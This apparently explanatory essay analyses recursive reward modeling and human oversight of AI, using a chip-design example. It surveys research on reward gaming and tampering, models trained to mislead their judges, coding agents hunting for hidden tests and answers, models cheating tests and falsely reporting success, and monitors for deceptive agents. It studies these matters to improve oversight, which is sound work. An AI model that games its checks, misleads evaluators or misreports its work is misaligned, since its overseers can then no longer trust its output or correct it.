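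The theorem also does not provide a practical training method. It proves that a good estimator exists, but the proof uses the true answers to construct it, and nobody would have those. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. This is an upper limit, not a measured size, but it suggests keeping the number of subclaims small. The guarantee holds on average rather than for each question, and it assumes that the person's answers in the last round are correct. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which the researchers have since fixed.

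For recursive reward modeling, the most transferable idea is to let helpers report uncertainty. A chip critic could tell the user that each of ten blocks has a 10% chance of containing the fault. The user could act on that estimate, and people could later score such estimates against the faults that turn up.

### Reducing honest error

For ordinary mistakes, Leike and colleagues suggested using ensembles of agents that do the same job and training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. A user can also spend more effort on the leaves of the tree. In the simple model, these remedies help in different circumstances.

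An ensemble lowers the share of wrong reports only to the extent that its members fail independently. Language models' errors correlate strongly, so a second source of evidence would probably help more than a fourth copy of the same helper. One heat helper could work from a simulator and another from measurements of a prototype, so that an error in the shared power table would no longer affect both.

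A critic, an agent that looks for mistakes, lowers c, the factor by which error is multiplied as it passes up a level, because it catches some wrong reports before they mislead anyone. It also raises false alarms, as OpenAI's CriticGPT did, and these can increase ε, the error each level adds. Suppose a critic halves c but raises ε from 2% to 3%. In a five-level graph with c at 1.5, the error at the top falls from 26.4% to 9.2%. If c was only 0.5, the error rises slightly, from 3.9% to 4.0%.

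The effect of more training on leaf tasks follows a similar pattern. An error at level 1 is multiplied by c four times before it reaches level 5, so halving the leaf error from 2% to 1% lowers the error at level 5 from 26.4% to 21.3% when c is 1.5, but only from 3.9% to 3.8% when c is 0.5. In a graph that already damps errors, extra human effort helps more near the top, although each judgment there takes longer. Retraining a helper at the bottom also changes the inputs to the agents above it, as happened in OpenAI's book project.

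Shared leaves are an exception. In the example of three heat reports that all rely on one power table, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If the three heat helpers already make no errors of their own, training them further won't lower that rate. Halving the table's error rate would halve the majority's error rate.

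## What happens when judgment at the lowest level is weak

Further training leads to better power tables only if the people judging them can tell good ones from bad ones. If they can't, the harm depends on whether their mistakes are random or all in the same direction.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Collecting feedback from more people reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it makes an error more likely when a shared bias makes each person more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose people compare two power tables, and each person independently picks the better one 60% of the time. The majority of 25 people is then right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 people about 98%. If a shared preference for tidy tables lowers each person's chance to 40%, those figures fall to about 15% and 2%.

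In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games using comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs a program made the comparisons from the real game score, so the researchers could add random mistakes at any rate they chose. Their human raters mislabeled between 5% and 10% of the clips. Random mistakes at that rate did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare.

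Raters also had consistent preferences that differed from the game's score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized the agent for dying, which the game does not do, and the agent became passive. In all three games, feedback from people gave clearly worse results than feedback from the program. Random mislabeling accounts for part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong, extra feedback from the raters improved the results significantly, so more labels can still help when people reward something slightly different from the score.

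Training can also make a rare mistake common. Suppose a judge gives its highest scores to chip designs with a particular flaw, which one design in a thousand has, and judges all other designs correctly. The judge is 99.9% accurate on a random batch of designs. But reinforcement learning moves the designer toward whatever scores highest, so by the end of training every design may have the flaw.

Something like this happened when Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models in an Atari experiment. The damage was worst in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward models had learned only roughly when points arrive, and an agent can exploit imprecise timing. The missed shots that Leike described in the Future of Life Institute interview fit this pattern, since the reward model gave reward for a shot that was about to hit. Random labeling mistakes also contribute. With noisy labels,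 even reward models that kept learning went through periods when their predicted reward rose while the real score fell.

### A confident report on its way up

Suppose the simulator that people use to check the phone chip's power table cannot model the modem. One version of the power helper reports a total of 4 watts plus an unknown amount for the modem, probably 1 to 3 watts. Another version reports a total of 5.0 watts and gives a figure for every block. The rows that people can check are equally good in both tables. Three people in four prefer the table without gaps, so the reward model scores it about 1.1 points higher, and training produces a helper that fills in every row.

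People who judge heat reports now read a complete table. A report based on 5.0 watts predicts 44 degrees, which agrees with the table, so they reasonably pass it. The more candid table would have shown that the phone might reach 50 degrees.

Through training, the chip designer then learns to exploit this gap. Moving work into the modem lowers the power in rows where the table is correct and raises it only in the row that the helper makes up, so the heat verdicts improve while the chip gets hotter. This can happen without any agent intending to deceive anyone, because reinforcement learning favors designs that score well.

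More care near the top helps little, because even a thousand more comparisons between designs would all rest on the same modem row. In the simple model of error growth, each level adds a fixed error, but here the error rises as the designer trains. A measurement from a prototype would expose the problem, as would a leaf judge who asked where the modem figure came from.

### Judges who approve more and know less

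Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reward modeling makes a language model's wrong answers harder to catch. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for reward modeling with language models.) They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. People judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

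| Task | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. After training, they backed wrong answers with invented statistics that looked authoritative, and they kept their arguments consistent where the untrained model had contradicted itself. Their programs became harder to read, so judges relied on a few tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but had an error that judges could easily find.

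The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not slacking. A probe that reads a model's internal activations, a common detection method, did little better than chance here, although it had spotted deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly in earlier work. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the weak reward was the cause.

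Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the study's code cut the reading passages drastically during training. In roughly 87% of the examples, the model could not have determined the answer from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking did not return, so the original result looks fragile. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

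Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong it is in practice. Without the passage, the reward model was like a leaf judge in an evaluation graph that cannot see what its verdict depends on. If the original human results hold up, training against that judge produced arguments that also misled people who had the passage, so a better-informed judge one level up could still be misled. With the passage restored, the same kind of training mostly taught the model to be right. This is a reason to improve what leaf judges can see before collecting more labels.

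### Cheating on the hardest tasks

Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that gives some bad behavior a high score, as in Hero. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, players can run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario World, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. A better reward model helps against gaming, but preventing tampering requires more secure software and feedback. Persuading a judge with invented evidence falls between the two, because the people giving feedback are part of the process that sets the reward.

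Judgment at the leaves can still be weak when programs replace people there. Developers train coding agents on real software projects and reward them for passing the tests. In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models unfamiliar problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still tried to find it. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the database that stores that history, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments where such searches worked.

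*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and finds that reinforcement learning is associated with substantially more reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models earned high visible reward but did badly on a hidden safety objective, and more reinforcement learning did not correct this.

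The cheating that Gui observed was concentrated on the hardest problems. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites similar figures from AI developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Recursive reward modeling is meant for hard tasks, so these rates matter more than an average over easy ones.

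In his 2023 talk, Leike raised the worry that a model might recognize when a task is above its judges' level and learn that any behavior is acceptable there. The coding results fit that worry, but a simpler explanation is that honest work succeeds on easy tasks, so a shortcut gains nothing there. In either case, a sample of tasks that people can judge makes the model look better than it is. Suppose 90% of an agent's tasks are within its judges' reach and it is always honest on those, but it cheats on half of the rest. It then cheats on 5% of its tasks overall, but judges who audit 1,000 of its outputs may find no cheating and conclude that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

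In his 2024 talk, Leike made what he called a bold claim, that getting models to use their full ability on supervision would also help a lot against deception. A monitor about as capable as the agent would catch the deception, provided that detecting bad behavior is easier than producing it. An agent waiting for the right moment to misbehave would also have to use some of its capacity on every task to decide whether that moment has come. The weak point is the monitor's training, because people have to reward it for catching bad behavior. If they can't recognize that behavior on the hardest tasks, the monitor may never learn to report it.

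Bowkis and colleagues suggest avoiding some of this difficulty by testing with research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. These look like open problems to the model, but the researchers know the results.

### AI judges and written principles

A user who lacks good judges at the lowest level might use a language model instead. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles, a model compares pairs of answers against them, and its choices train the reward model.

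Written principles supply a standard that people can read, argue about and change, and an AI judge can apply it to every output. In the modem example, a rule such as "prefer tables that mark rows the helper could not check" would remove a bias that voting among biased judges could not. But someone has to notice the bias first, and the rule doesn't help the judge tell whether a figure is right. An AI judge that also cannot model the modem will look for marked rows, and a helper can learn to mark a few harmless ones.

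Language models tend to favor their own output when they act as judges. If the judge and the agent are the same model, this bias rewards the agent for staying as it is and penalizes the human examples that could improve it.

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model's grades ranked ten AI assistants almost as people did. Ten AI agents had each built one of the assistants from the same raw language model, choosing the data and writing the training code themselves, and visitors then voted blind between the assistants' answers. The ranking from those votes had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on WildBench, a test that a language model grades, and 0.10 with the ranking on a mathematics competition with fixed answers.

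An AI judge can therefore stand in for people quite well in predicting what people like. But people tended to prefer the longer answer, which won 72% of the decisive votes, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. An AI judge that reproduces people's ratings this closely has probably picked up some of their preference for length.

Without fresh human judgments, these biases persist, and the system cannot detect that users' needs have changed or that an agent has interpreted a principle in a way its writers never imagined. The problem gets worse if each new judge learns from the previous judge's verdicts, because a slight misreading can then pass from one generation to the next without causing any disagreement among the judges.

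### The case of alignment research

Weak judgment at the leaves is most serious for alignment research, the task that Leike most wanted to automate. In Filan's 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said that OpenAI planned to train a roughly human-level AI researcher and have it work out how to align its successors. He said that plain reward modeling wouldn't be enough, because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing.

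Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such a plan could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. The plan must produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next agent is secretly pursuing its own goal. That estimate depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

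Judging how well an experiment predicts real behavior is one such task. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system a real chance to do harm, so they have to run substitute tests and decide how much weight to give the results. Combining results from several papers is another. Suppose the chance that an agent is scheming starts at 10%, and each of ten papers would halve the odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.01%. If they all rest on the same assumption and add nothing to each other, it falls only to about 5%. Someone who treated these overlapping papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred, even if every paper were sound.

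Human research has such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in work by AI agents. Training for approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents share weights and training data, so their papers can contain the same errors, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read. Some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to understand.

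In most sciences, later results correct errors like these. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the medium that supposedly carried light, after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in recursive reward modeling and similar methods. Dividing an assessment still leaves questions on which experts disagree, such as how relevant a given experiment is, and the methods have no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another. They grant that dividing a task helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but leave open how often that is true of alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes from inside the field. It rests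 on argument, not experiment, and carries the most weight where outcomes arrive too late or are too dangerous to wait for, unlike in chip design, where a flawed chip eventually overheats in testing.

### Fresh feedback and audits

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. In normal training, human raters labeled new clips about every six hours. The full schedule called for 6,800 labels, about nine hours of work. These labels were enough to keep reward hacking from persisting because the raters could see the exploits on the screen. When an exploit convinces the judges, as invented statistics did, more labels from the same judges reinforce it.

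Huang and colleagues give a recent example of how much feedback a round of development may use. After the first round, each agent received the votes from between 213 and 276 comparisons involving its own assistant, along with the questions and answers, and had three more days to train. Eight of the ten assistants then narrowed their rating gap with a reference model from NVIDIA. The median gain was 28 rating points, enough to raise an even chance of winning a comparison to 54%. The assistant that gained the most had been giving very short answers. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its deficit shrank from 207 points to 35.

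Every agent received feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of three more days of training. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. One assistant also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety.

A few hundred votes can reveal a habit that appears in most answers, such as terseness, but they are far less likely to reveal a rare flaw in one kind of work. For example, only about 8% of the visitors' questions concerned coding, or roughly 20 comparisons per assistant.

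The same study demonstrates a way to correct a shared bias once someone has identified it. Huang and colleagues fitted the ratings with an extra term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(ln 10 × (r_A − r_B) + γ · z)

r is an assistant's rating before the researchers rescaled it to points, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The term z records how the two answers differ in length, lists, headings and bold text, and γ is how strongly voters responded to those differences. Including this term makes the ratings exclude the effect of these style differences. NVIDIA's model led the best assistant by 1,182 to 1,161 without the term, but the two were almost level with it, at 1,094 and 1,095.

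A user could treat power tables the same way, fitting a term for the number of filled-in rows and dropping it when the reward model scores new tables. This corrects only biases that someone can name and measure, and it may also remove credit for useful details.

Random checks down to the leaves have a similar limit, because repeating a judgment with the same people and time limit repeats their blind spots. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers. Judges who had three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time, even before the model had trained against a reward model. A user with a fixed budget might therefore do better to check fewer outputs and give each check more time, better tools and different people. Part of the sample should come from the highest-scoring outputs, because training concentrates exploits there.

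### Known outcomes

Measured outcomes, such as the temperature of a prototype chip, can replace judgment where they exist. Gui's results suggest that an agent may exploit the measurement itself, so the user has to keep the answers and the instruments out of its reach.

Leike's 2024 talk described an experiment that uses known outcomes to cope with a weak judge. An honest prover model tried to solve grade-school math problems correctly and convince a small verifier model, while a second, sneaky prover tried to convince the same verifier of wrong solutions. The verifier learned to tell their solutions apart. People had 45 seconds to judge each of the honest prover's solutions, and they became faster and more accurate as training went on. When the team trained the prover for correctness alone, people's accuracy fell.

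The verifier was a weak judge, much like the reward models in Wen and colleagues' study, but training with it made the solutions easier to check. The results differed because the correct answers were known, so every convincing wrong solution could be labeled wrong and the verifier could learn from it. However, the prover solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike thought the team should have let the prover work out the answer first and only then write a solution for the verifier.

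### Generalizing from easy tasks

Known answers are available mostly for easy tasks, so this approach works on hard tasks only if what a model learns on the easy ones carries over. Leike presented this kind of generalization as the main alternative to having AI systems assist the judges. It means training the model on tasks that people can supervise well and relying on it to behave the same way on the others.

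OpenAI tested a version of this problem while Leike was there. Researchers trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. On standard language tasks, the larger model often did better than its supervisor, even when it had been trained with about 10,000 times as much compute. On reward modeling, the larger models barely outperformed their supervisors. Leike took this as some evidence that unaided human feedback will not scale, though he noted that people differ from small models.

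More recent results are also discouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests used data that was too clean. In one experiment, they trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell right from wrong solutions to word problems. They made the data more realistic in three ways. Some prompts included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, whether or not it was right. Some training sets consisted almost entirely of correct examples. Others mixed in political opinions, which have no correct answer.

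None of the methods tested was reliable under these conditions, including those that use no labels at all. Combining several methods helped only partly. When a text had two features, such as political leaning and factual accuracy, most methods picked up the more noticeable one even if the prompt asked for the other. The tests used Llama 3.1 models that gave verdicts without written reasoning, so stronger models might do better. But in an evaluation graph, a confident tone is a noticeable feature that these methods could pick up instead of accuracy.

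Bowkis and colleagues also raise a problem of principle. A user might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it will then design good new ones, but someone still has to judge a new design to find out whether the skill carried over. They suggest training on the easy task and using a method such as recursive reward modeling only to check the result.

For the phone chip, the heat helper could train on chips whose temperatures people have already measured, and the full graph would evaluate only a sample of new designs. At 13 human judgments per design, checking 100 designs takes 1,300 judgments, a tenth of what it takes to label 1,000 designs for training. The people making those judgments would still have to notice when a modem figure is unsupported.
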